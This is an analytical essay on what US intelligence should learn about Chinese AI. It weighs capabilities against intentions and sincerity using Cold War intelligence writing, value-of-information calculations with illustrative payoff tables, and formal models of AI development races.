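# Capabilities or intentions: what US intelligence on Chinese AI should try to learn

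## What capabilities, intentions and sincerity mean

Intelligence services estimate a foreign state's capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, and its intentions, meaning what it plans or wants to do. US officers have argued since the First World War over which deserves more trust and effort. The same choice now arises over China and artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese companies build some of the strongest AI systems in the world, Chinese officials say publicly that AI carries grave risks, and the US government would like to know more about both.

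Suppose an American official could learn either how many months China's best AI trails America's or whether China's leaders truly fear losing control of AI, but not both. US companies could probably pause for several months of safety testing and stay ahead if China trails by two years, but they might lose the lead if it trails by two months. If the fear is real, a joint limit on the most dangerous work would be worth trying, but if China's leaders are pretending, the official would want inspectors or no agreement at all. Both answers look useful, and comparing them takes some care because "capability" and "intention" are less precise than they seem.

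A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best US models, usually measured in months. A gap of six months means that the best Chinese models now perform about as well as the best US models did six months ago. Estimates of the gap vary with the tests used, and outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use.

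### Capability as a course of action

The CIA took its idea of capability from the armed forces. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, Abbot Smith defined capabilities as "courses of action within the power of a foreign nation or organization" that would affect US security interests if taken. The paper appeared in an in-house journal in January 1956, in an issue the CIA (2019) later released.

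A military intelligence officer collects facts about terrain, troops, supplies and morale. For Smith, this took up nine-tenths of the labour, but the officer could state a capability only after working out what the enemy could do with it all. By this standard, a statement of capability would be something like that Chinese operators can run enough copies of a model to probe a US power company's network day and night. The number of chips in Chinese data centres and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, are evidence for such a statement rather than capabilities themselves, and it takes judgement to get from one to the other.

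Smith then distinguished gross capabilities from net ones. A gross capability is what a state could do if nobody opposed it. One of his examples was that the Chinese Communists could send about 150,000 troops to Indochina and support them there, which leaves open whether the United States could stop them. A net capability is what a state could do once opposition is taken into account. Here Smith cited an estimate that the Chinese Communists could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces opposed them. He pointed out that if the United States and the Soviet Union grew stronger in the same proportion, the gross capabilities of each would rise but their net capabilities would stay the same.

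Something similar happens when Chinese models improve a great deal in a year and the capability gap stays the same because US models improved too. But the gap alone doesn't measure net capability, which also depends on what defenders do with their lead. Suppose a Chinese model six months behind the frontier learns to find a certain class of software flaw. The US lead does little to stop an attacker with that model unless American defenders used their own, better models to find and patch those flaws during the six months.

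Smith argued that policymakers need the net figure, but US intelligence was badly placed to supply it. Military authorities warned analysts not to judge American plans, so no national estimate described how a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would fare against the forces it would meet. AI presents a similar obstacle, because an agency cannot work out China's net position without knowing what US laboratories have built but not released, and how well US networks are defended.

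Harold Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, disliked both of Smith's terms, gross and net capability. He replied that the Soviets could do almost anything if unopposed, so a strictly gross capability has no practical meaning. A net capability changes whenever the circumstances do, so it isn't a fixed sum like a company's net income. Kehm would have used only the word "capabilities" and stated the conditions each time. He seems right about the conditions, even if Smith's terms are still handy. "China can match today's best US model by next summer" is a weak claim without a condition such as "if it keeps its present access to foreign chips".

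### The argument for capabilities first

US Army officers once began an estimate by guessing the enemy's mission, then deduced the enemy's moves from it. In Kehm's account, the army gave up this method after the First World War because it involved too much clairvoyance. An instructor at the Command and General Staff School illustrated the problem with a general who had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. Even a correct reading of that general's intentions in the morning would have been out of date within hours, although his troops and guns stayed the same all day.

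The classic argument is mostly that capabilities are easier to observe than intentions and slower to change. Troops, factories and data centres are physical and take months or years to build, so an outsider can count them, and the count will still be roughly right a week later. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Belfer Center, 2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato explains why the two countries' intentions are harder to judge. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Aggressive states try to look peaceful, while peaceful ones may try to look aggressive to deter attack. Intentions can also change when new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds. Rosato adds that historians with access to the archives still dispute whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet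 Union wanted security or domination.

Four scholars answered Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), but the field has not settled the question. Kehm had thought that a government's intentions are easier to read than a single commander's, because past actions, domestic pressures and economic circumstances visibly shape them. But he warned that deception was a real danger and that nobody could yet measure intentions as precisely as capabilities.

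The claim that capabilities change slowly needs more qualification than it usually gets. Kehm noted that Germany's ability to oppose the Normandy landings shrank between September 1943 and June 1944 far more than anyone could have predicted. Politics can also upset a technical forecast. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996), Nye gave the example of Iran, which might need ten years to build a nuclear weapon on its own, but could need dramatically less time if nuclear material and experts leaked out of the former Soviet Union. Nye had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint judgements of the US agencies.

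Chinese AI has a comparable shortcut in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that China-based companies distill US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a forecast of Chinese models based only on Chinese chips would be too low, and its accuracy would depend partly on how well US companies guard their systems.

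### Why estimators cannot avoid judging intentions

Any large state could do a vast number of things that would affect the United States. No analyst can list them all, and no policymaker would read the list. Smith therefore had to say which capabilities an estimate should leave out. Unimportant ones were easy to drop. Improbable ones were harder, and he gave three grounds for calling a course of action improbable:

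- It serves none of the country's objectives, or runs against them. Britain could conquer Iceland, and this would affect US interests, but Smith knew of no British purpose that it would serve in peacetime.
- The country's political, moral or psychological compulsions stand in the way. Smith thought that a strictly preventive American war on the Soviet Union was unlikely for this reason.
- The consequences would be so bad that the action would not pay.

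Each of these is a judgement of intention, whatever it is called. Military doctrine discouraged leaving out any enemy capability as improbable. Smith understood the reason, since few people had foreseen that Tito, the Yugoslav leader, would turn against Stalin, or that the United States would give up isolationism. His rule was to reject many capabilities as improbable but none as impossible. The gravest capabilities stayed in the estimates even if they were improbable. He judged a deliberate Soviet war on the United States highly improbable, for example, but no estimate on the Soviet Union would omit it.

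An analyst of Chinese AI has to narrow the possibilities in the same way. Beijing could let its companies keep publishing their best models for anyone to run, reserve those models for the army, merge the leading laboratories into one state project, or stop training larger models altogether. Nobody gives these options equal space in an estimate, and analysts choose which to drop based on what they think Beijing wants.

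Kehm saw that planners who try to avoid judging intentions by preparing for the most dangerous thing the enemy could do are tacitly assuming that the enemy will choose to do it. The result is a worst-case estimate, which takes the most dangerous plausible reading of incomplete evidence. The assumption can also distort the count of capabilities. Frank Stech (1979), in *Political and Military Intervention Estimation*, traced overestimates of capability to unspoken assumptions that the rival was hostile and would build as much as it could. The famous example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US estimates credited Moscow with many more long-range missiles than it had.

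Capability estimates also influence judgements of intention. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 documents and reports to examine British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The evidence best fits the thesis that intelligence agencies infer intentions largely from weapons inventories, which they know most about, while political leaders rely on their own expectations and on vivid impressions from meeting their counterparts. An official who asks for better intelligence on Chinese intentions may therefore receive an assessment based largely on Chinese capabilities.

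Kehm concluded that estimates should cover both capabilities and intentions. He proposed that every estimate include a separate paragraph on enemy intentions, in which analysts would either give the evidence for a particular intention or say that they had no reliable indications. He thought switching entirely to intentions would be worse than the existing bias against them.

### Secrets and mysteries

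Nye distinguished secrets from mysteries, and a capability or an intention can be either. A secret is something a spy could steal, such as the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile. A mystery is a question that theft cannot answer, because the people a spy would steal from do not know the answer either. Nye's example was whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power in Russia a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

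In a Smithsonian magazine article, *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, distinguished puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle is a question that has an answer, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The answer to a mystery depends on many factors and how they will interact in future, so an analyst can only identify the important ones and reason about them. Treverton thought US intelligence had gone wrong over Iraq's weapons by treating them purely as a puzzle. If analysts had thought more about Saddam Hussein's position, they might have asked whether he feared his neighbours more than he feared the United States, and so boasted of weapons he lacked.

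Capabilities and intentions do not correspond neatly to secrets and mysteries. The number of advanced chips in a Chinese data centre is a secret. The date on which a Chinese laboratory will reach some future level of performance is largely a mystery, since the laboratory's own staff do not know whether their next training run will work. As for intentions, a briefing on AI risk that Chinese leaders have already received is a secret that someone could in principle steal.

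Sincerity about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm through misuse or loss of human control, involves both secrets and mysteries. Chinese leaders are sincere if they believe their stated concern about this risk and would make real sacrifices to reduce it. Their belief is a secret, though a hard one to learn because only a few people know it. Their willingness to make sacrifices is closer to a mystery. Even a perfect spy who could report their beliefs might be unable to predict their conduct, because they may not know today whether they would halt a model that promised a large military advantage. The decision could depend on how far ahead the United States was or whether there had just been a frightening accident.

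Nye thought that much of the good analysis of mysteries comes from open sources, and that agencies focused on stealing secrets can miss this. Espionage may therefore add less to what analysts know about sincerity than the importance of the subject would suggest.

### Three things that "Chinese intentions" can mean

People commonly use the phrase "Chinese intentions" without distinguishing between hostile plans towards the United States, an ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and sincerity about catastrophic risk. AGI is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work.

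The academic literature usually deals with hostile plans. Yarhi-Milo defines "political intentions" as a rival's plans for the existing international order, and she sorts states into those determined to expand, those that wait for an easy opportunity and those content with what they have. Rosato is concerned with plans to threaten or use force. A government could use the AI models it already has to break into American pipelines without caring about AGI or having an opinion about catastrophe. The House Homeland Security Committee described the release of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, as a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. This is also a claim about plans toward other countries, and its truth doesn't depend on Beijing's views about AGI.

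A state could equally want AGI without hostile plans. A government with a shrinking workforce, for example, might seek it for economic growth and think talk of catastrophe overblown. Evidence that a state wants AGI is easy to misread. US intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. But AI leadership is a wider goal than AGI, and a country could pursue it through cheap models and factory robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus.

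A government can also be sincere about catastrophic risk alone, if it is content with the world as it is and so afraid of losing control of AGI that it wants nobody to build it, itself included. But sincerity can also coexist with either of the other two, which is more awkward for the American official. Leaders who planned to seize Taiwan might still want to prevent anyone from getting models that help make pathogens, since an epidemic would kill Chinese people too. Leaders who feared losing control of AGI might still race to build it because they trusted no one else to do so safely. Evidence that Beijing is sincere would therefore not show that it is friendly, or even that it will slow down.

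The reasons for concealment also differ. A state that plans an attack wants to hide the plan. A state that fears AI catastrophe and wants others to be careful usually gains by making the fear known, although it might play the fear down to get better terms in a negotiation. But an insincere state can use the same words, and both Washington and Beijing have voiced concern about AI's risks, as ABC News noted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Analysts are therefore interested in costly signals, which are acts that an insincere state would lose too much by imitating.

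### The decisions at stake

Knowledge matters to strategy when it could change someone's decision. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy in July as being at a crucial crossroads. Five decisions could depend on what the United States learns about Chinese AI.

- **How much of a lead to spend on safety.** US developers who are ahead can use some of the time to test their models and fix what they find. They need to know how much time they have, and also whether Chinese developers would use the pause to overtake them.
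- **Chip export controls.** Washington decides which advanced chips, and which machines for making them, companies may sell to China. The effect depends on how much compute China already has and how fast it can make its own. Intentions come in through the question of what China would do with more.
- **An agreement with China on dangerous AI.** With verification, meaning that each party can check whether the other complies, the United States can rely on what its inspectors or instruments find. Without verification it has to rely much more on Beijing's sincerity. Even a verified agreement needs a partner willing to sign, and US negotiators need a good idea of Chinese compute to know what they should be checking.
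- **Defence against Chinese systems.** The House committee's recommendations include finding out which Chinese models are running in the United States, sharing information about threats, and imposing costs on illicit extraction from American models. Most of this calls for knowledge of what the models can do and where they are. Hostile plans affect how urgent the work is. A network operator has to patch the same flaw whether or not Beijing is sincere about catastrophic risk.
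- **Preventive action.** The United States could try to stop a Chinese AI project by sabotage, cyberattack or force before it produced something that Washington could not counter. The case for doing so would require confidence that the project was close to success and that Beijing would use the result against the United States or lose control of it. An error on either point could start a war for nothing.

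## Calculating which knowledge would change a decision

Of these five decisions, how much of a lead to give up for safety depends mainly on the capability gap, while whether to accept an agreement without verification depends mainly on Beijing's sincerity. An official needs a common unit to compare the two kinds of knowledge. Decision analysis, which breaks a choice down into options, probabilities and payoffs, provides one called the value of information. It measures how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it.

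### Paying a clairvoyant

Ronald Howard set out the idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. He imagined a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and asked how much it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest rival bid. To find out, the company compares its expected profit with and without that information. Information is worth something only if some possible answer would change the choice, so if the company would submit the same bid whatever the clairvoyant said, it should pay nothing.

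*Value of Information*, a University of Illinois engineering lecture by Gross, calculates what forecasts are worth to an investor choosing between a risky stock and a savings account. Without a forecast, the investor would buy the stock, which has the higher expected return, 580. A forecast that the market will rise is therefore worth nothing, but a forecast that it will stay flat or fall has value because the investor would switch to savings. Perfect forecasts would raise the expected return to 1,000, so they are worth 420. Forecasts from an economist with a decent but imperfect record are worth 242.

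In general, let p(s) be the decision-maker's probability that the world is in state s, such as "China is far behind", and let U(a, s) be the payoff of action a in that state. Then:

Value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

The first term is the average payoff when the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it. It averages over the states because nobody knows in advance what the clairvoyant will say. The second term is the highest average payoff the decision-maker can get by choosing an action now, without knowing the state.

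Real sources make mistakes. If q(m | s) is the probability that a source sends report m when the true state is s, then:

Value of imperfect information = Σₘ maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · q(m | s) · U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

The action can now depend only on the report. The source's value is never below zero, since the decision-maker can ignore it, and never above the value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives equivalent formulas for public health and also subtracts what a study costs. The same subtraction would apply to a satellite or an agent in Beijing.

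The CIA considered a similar method during the Cold War. In *A Value for Information*, Oldham used simulated nuclear wars to work out which facts about Soviet forces were most worth collecting. The simulated American planner assigned weapons using an estimate that was wrong by a chosen amount, and Oldham compared the resulting damage to the United States with the damage when the estimate was right. With the forces expected for about 1970, locating Soviet missile sites more precisely than within about 1,500 feet brought no benefit. Even with much smaller and more accurate American weapons and much tougher Soviet sites, precision beyond about 300 feet brought no benefit. Oldham proposed valuing better information at the cost of the extra weapons needed to reduce the damage by the same amount.

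Estimates of the capability gap probably have a similar limit. If a round of safety testing takes three months, the decision may be the same whether China trails by 14 months or 18. But Oldham's method could not have valued knowledge of intentions, such as whether Moscow wanted a war, because each simulation began with one.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. All payoffs run from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best.

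In decision A, the United States has a lead in AI and must choose how to use it.

| Decision A | China is far behind (probability 0.6) | China is close (probability 0.4) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for safety | 90 | 30 | 66 |
| Press on | 60 | 50 | 56 |

In decision B, the United States can offer China an agreement on mutual restraint, but neither side could check whether the other was complying.

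| Decision B | Beijing is sincere (probability 0.4) | Beijing is insincere (probability 0.6) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer restraint | 85 | 20 | 46 |
| No deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A single probability such as 0.6 may look too tidy when analysts disagree. In 2011, advisers told President Obama that the chance Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, was anything from 30% to 95%. He complained that this left him more confused rather than more certain, and settled on about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range always implies a single number when someone has to choose between actions. If 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the decision-maker should act on 60%. They recommend that analysts state separately how far that number might move as new intelligence comes in, because a leader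 needs to know this to decide whether to act or wait.

In decision A, the United States would slow down if it learned nothing more, which gives an average of 66. With perfect knowledge of the gap, it would slow down if China were far behind and press on if China were close, which gives an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 74 − 66 = 8.

Now suppose the source is right 90% of the time, whichever state is true. If it reports that China is far behind, nothing changes, since the United States was going to slow down anyway. If it reports that China is close, the United States presses on instead. The chance that the source reports China is close and is right is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and switching then gains 20 points. The chance that it reports this and is wrong is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and switching then loses 30 points. The source is therefore worth 0.36 × 20 −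 0.06 × 30 = 5.4 points.

In decision B, the United States would make no deal if it learned nothing more, for a payoff of 50. If it knew for certain whether Beijing was sincere, it would make the offer only when Beijing was, for an average payoff of 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 50 = 64. That knowledge is therefore worth 14, almost twice as much as perfect knowledge of the gap.

But a source that is right only 60% of the time is worth only 1.2 points. It will report "sincere" correctly with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and wrongly with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Making the offer gains 35 points in the first case and loses 30 in the second, which gives 0.24 × 35 − 0.24 × 30 = 1.2. As Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice implies, the value is low because a report of "sincere" raises the probability of sincerity only from 40% to 50%. A report of "close" from the better source, by comparison, cuts the probability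 that China is far behind from 60% to 14%.

| How often the source is right | Value of a source on the gap | Value of a source on sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 100% | 8 | 14 |

At every level of accuracy in the table, the source on sincerity is worth more than an equally accurate source on the gap. The source on the gap is worth more only if it is much more reliable. A source on sincerity has to be right about 73% of the time to match the 5.4, and below about 56% it is worth nothing.

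The old argument that capabilities are easier to observe than intentions is a reason to expect some difference in reliability, but not necessarily one as large as 90% versus 60%. The ranking in this example depends on the size of that difference.

### When an answer is worth nothing

Suppose the two countries find a way to verify the agreement, so the United States would catch cheating early and could respond. The offer would still be worth 85 if Beijing is sincere, but it would now be worth 60 instead of 20 if Beijing is insincere. Both values are higher than the 50 from making no offer, so the United States should make the offer whatever it believes about Beijing's sincerity. Knowing for certain whether Beijing is sincere would therefore be worth 0, down from 14.

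Verification also raises the average payoff of the decision from 50 to 70, so it is worth 20 before its costs. That is more than a perfect spy would be worth, because verification improves the deal itself, while knowing that Beijing is insincere only lets the United States walk away with 50. With weaker verification, knowing whether Beijing is sincere would still have some value. If verification raised the payoff with an insincere partner only to 40, making the offer would have a higher average payoff than walking away, but perfect knowledge of sincerity would still be worth 6. The example assumes that Beijing would accept inspection, but even a sincere government might refuse it to protect military secrets.

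It is uncertain how soon such verification could exist. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation. The report recommends that a US national laboratory develop ways to check compliance, including chips that would need a licence to run or would refuse to link into large clusters. It cites a RAND study that found such mechanisms possible in principle but perhaps several years away, and a more optimistic proposal in which good prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. Until some such mechanism works, it remains useful to know whether Beijing is sincere.

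Knowledge can also be worth nothing because the decision-maker is already confident. Suppose the United States is 90% sure China is far behind. Slowing down is the better choice as long as this probability is above 40%. If the source that is right 90% of the time reports that China is close, the probability falls only to 50%, and the United States should still slow down. No report would change the choice, so the source is worth 0. A source would have to be right more than 93% of the time to be worth anything, and even perfect knowledge would be worth only 2.

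This is a good reason not to collect more intelligence if the 90% is justified, but often it may not be. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. An official who is 90% sure that China is far behind, but ought to be 58% sure, will calculate that the source is worth nothing when it is worth 5.8.

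Officials can also end up worse off by trusting a source too much. Under the original odds, if they believe a source is 90% reliable but it is right only 58% of the time, using it leaves them about 3 points worse off than ignoring it. The formula never gives a negative value, but only because it assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the source is.

Friedman's data are quick survey answers rather than formal intelligence estimates, and the record for formal estimates is mixed. One study he reviews found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. Such training seems worth trying before anyone cancels a collection programme on the grounds that the answer is already known.

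### What the arithmetic leaves out

The payoffs are the weakest part of the example. Health economists can calculate payoffs because they have a rough exchange rate between money and health. Jackson and colleagues note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) will pay around £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of life in good health. But there is no accepted rate for trading months of an AI lead against a chance of catastrophe.

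Disagreement over payoffs can affect the value of intelligence more than disagreement over China does. An official who thinks that losing a close race would be a disaster might give slowing down a payoff of 10 rather than 30 if China is close, which raises the value of perfect knowledge of the gap from 8 to 16. Another official, who thinks that safety work achieves little, might give slowing down a payoff of 55 rather than 90 if China is far behind. Pressing on is then better whether China is close or far behind, so knowledge of the gap is worth nothing. These two officials could agree on every fact about Chinese AI and still disagree about whether to spend money learning more.

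The formulas also assume that China won't change its behavior in response to US intelligence gathering. *Value of information in noncooperative games* by Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) shows how information can harm the person who receives it when a rival can respond. Two manufacturers simultaneously choose how much to produce, and they earn equal profits. The rules then change so that the second sees the first's choice before making her own. The first now produces more, knowing that the second will see this and have to cut back. The second knows more than before but earns less. Promising to ignore what she has seen wouldn't help, because the first manufacturer wouldn't believe her.

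The one exception is zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that extra information can't hurt a player in such a game. The exception doesn't cover the United States and China, because both would lose from an AI catastrophe.

The formulas hold the probabilities fixed while the decision-maker learns, but competitors may change their behaviour in response to an attempt to learn about them. An earlier paper, *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, calls this one of the main differences from decisions without a rival, and shows that the value of information can still be defined once the model includes the competitors' reactions. If Beijing learned that Washington slows down whenever China appears far behind, Chinese laboratories would have a reason to hide their best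 models. The 90% source would then become less accurate because US policy relied on it. Formal models of technology races include such reactions explicitly.

Finally, the formulas assume that leaders revise their beliefs by the right amount and then act on them. Yarhi-Milo's evidence on political leaders gives reason to doubt this. If a president acted on only half of the reports that should change the choice, the source on the gap would be worth 2.7 rather than 5.4. Historical evidence is needed to judge how far leaders do respond to evidence.

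### Intelligence for a centralised AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single, government-controlled US AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. One recommendation is that the project devote significant intelligence resources to learning the true state of Chinese AI progress. A dedicated office would track the electricity that Chinese data centres use, the effect of export controls, chip smuggling, and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers. The office could do some of this work using public information, but would need the intelligence agencies for other parts.

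The argument is that a project whose leaders wrongly believe they are in a close race will take risks they would otherwise refuse. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken assessments of German and Soviet progress had caused much of the haste to build the atomic bomb. The report's more recent example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its release set off talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a fall in US technology shares, although later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing trends. The R1 example is weaker evidence than the report suggests, because people who are shocked by a rival's success have usually been underestimating the rival, even if they then overreact.

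The proposal does well on the main point when judged by the value of information, because it identifies a choice that the answer could change. Leaders who fear a close race might put the chance that China is far behind at 30%. Given the payoffs of decision A, they would press on. A 90% source would sometimes show them that they had time to slow down, and it would be worth 6.7 to them, compared with 5.4 to leaders already inclined to be careful. But the same intelligence would be worth nothing to a project that could not slow down, such as one ordered to reach AGI first no matter what. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends rules for pausing and a board with the legal power to stop training of a new model. Without something like these, the spending on intelligence would be hard to justify.

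The report would keep the intelligence office separate from the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster. The arithmetic supports this separation. With the original odds, a source is worth only 0.8 if it recognises every close race but also reports a close race in 40% of the cases where China is far behind.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee. Under the original odds, a source on the gap is worth nothing if it is right less than about 69% of the time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list how to measure the US lead among the open questions for a national project. They also consider such a project unacceptably dangerous and prefer an international halt. Someone who shares that view might set the payoff of pressing on at 20, whatever the gap. Slowing down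 would then be better in both cases, so tracking Chinese progress would have no value for this decision.

One of the crisis plans in Hastings-Woodhouse's report requires more than intelligence on Chinese progress, though the report doesn't compare that with intelligence on Chinese sincerity. If the US project paused because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the government would tell China, ideally with evidence that China could verify, and try to negotiate a non-proliferation treaty. This is close to decision B. Data on chips and electricity would help negotiators decide what to inspect but would be little help in judging whether Beijing meant to comply. The report relies on its verification project for that, so a treaty negotiated before the verification technology was ready would still depend on Beijing's sincerity.

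## What formal models of technology races imply

Unlike the value-of-information formulas, formal models of technology races let each side choose how careful to be based on what it expects from the other. In some of these races, both sides take greater risks once each knows how strong the other is, which complicates the case for gathering more intelligence.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

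*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3.

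A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much worse losing to the rival is than winning. With an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it finds the rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

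"Racing to the Precipice" compares three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and a maximum, μ, and a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the model's chance of disaster is 0 if teams know no one's capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if both know everything. The percentages depend entirely on the chosen inputs, so only their order is of interest.

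A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, since otherwise the stronger team wins with its precautions in place. If capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they both are. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

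The paper calls this "the curse of too much information", but it does not hold for all parameter values. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the same formulas give a 78% chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public.

### How surely a small lead wins

The higher score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. Two states each have a research capability x and choose a safety level s, and a state's performance is k = x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is:

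Pr(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here m is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead wins. A lead in performance of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and more than 99% if m is 50. With η for enmity, the expected payoff of state i is:

sᵢ · Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) · sⱼ · Pr(j wins)

A state that cuts its safety is more likely to win but less likely to survive if it does. If the two states know they are level, these payoffs imply that each will choose a safety of 2/(mη), up to the maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, that is 0.74 if m is 3, 0.37 if m is 6, and 0.11 if m is 20.

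Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little fear of losing, but states that discover a narrow gap both cut safety sharply. Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, the race is more dangerous when each state knows only its own capability if m is below 6, and when both capabilities are public if m is above 6.

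The switch happens because evenly matched rivals react strongly when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Once cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, they have much less reason to do it. If capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they expect to be behind, and a little more luck changes their behaviour only slightly.

The size of the effect varies a good deal. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas describe the extreme case in which even the smallest lead guarantees a win. For the plotted values of μ and η, they give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public, so the curse almost disappears. If μ is 2 instead, they give a risk of 30% when capabilities are private and 38% when they are public.

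This result depends on m, an unknown fact about the technology rather than about Chinese capabilities or intentions. US developers may learn more about it from their own research than spies could in Beijing. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. They assume both sides know m but point out that this may be wrong. A state that thinks its rival believes the race is decisive might cut corners even if it doesn't believe so itself. It would therefore be worth knowing what Chinese leaders believe about m, whatever its true value.

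### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one case for each combination of information and gap. The entries show how much risk the trailing state accepted.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | Low: South Africa's nuclear programme | High: the race for intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) |
| **Public capabilities** | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

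In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his arsenal but did not prove his claims. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. In the space race, President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Under the treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical means to build a bomb but stayed out of a race they would visibly have lost.

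The model's terms can describe these cases, but the cases are too few and too selected to test the model. Nobody has measured m or η for any of them, and other explanations also fit. Members of the treaty, for example, also got help with civilian nuclear technology and risked retaliation if they built weapons. The missile race depended on a mistake about a particular rival, whereas states in the model are uncertain but never systematically wrong.

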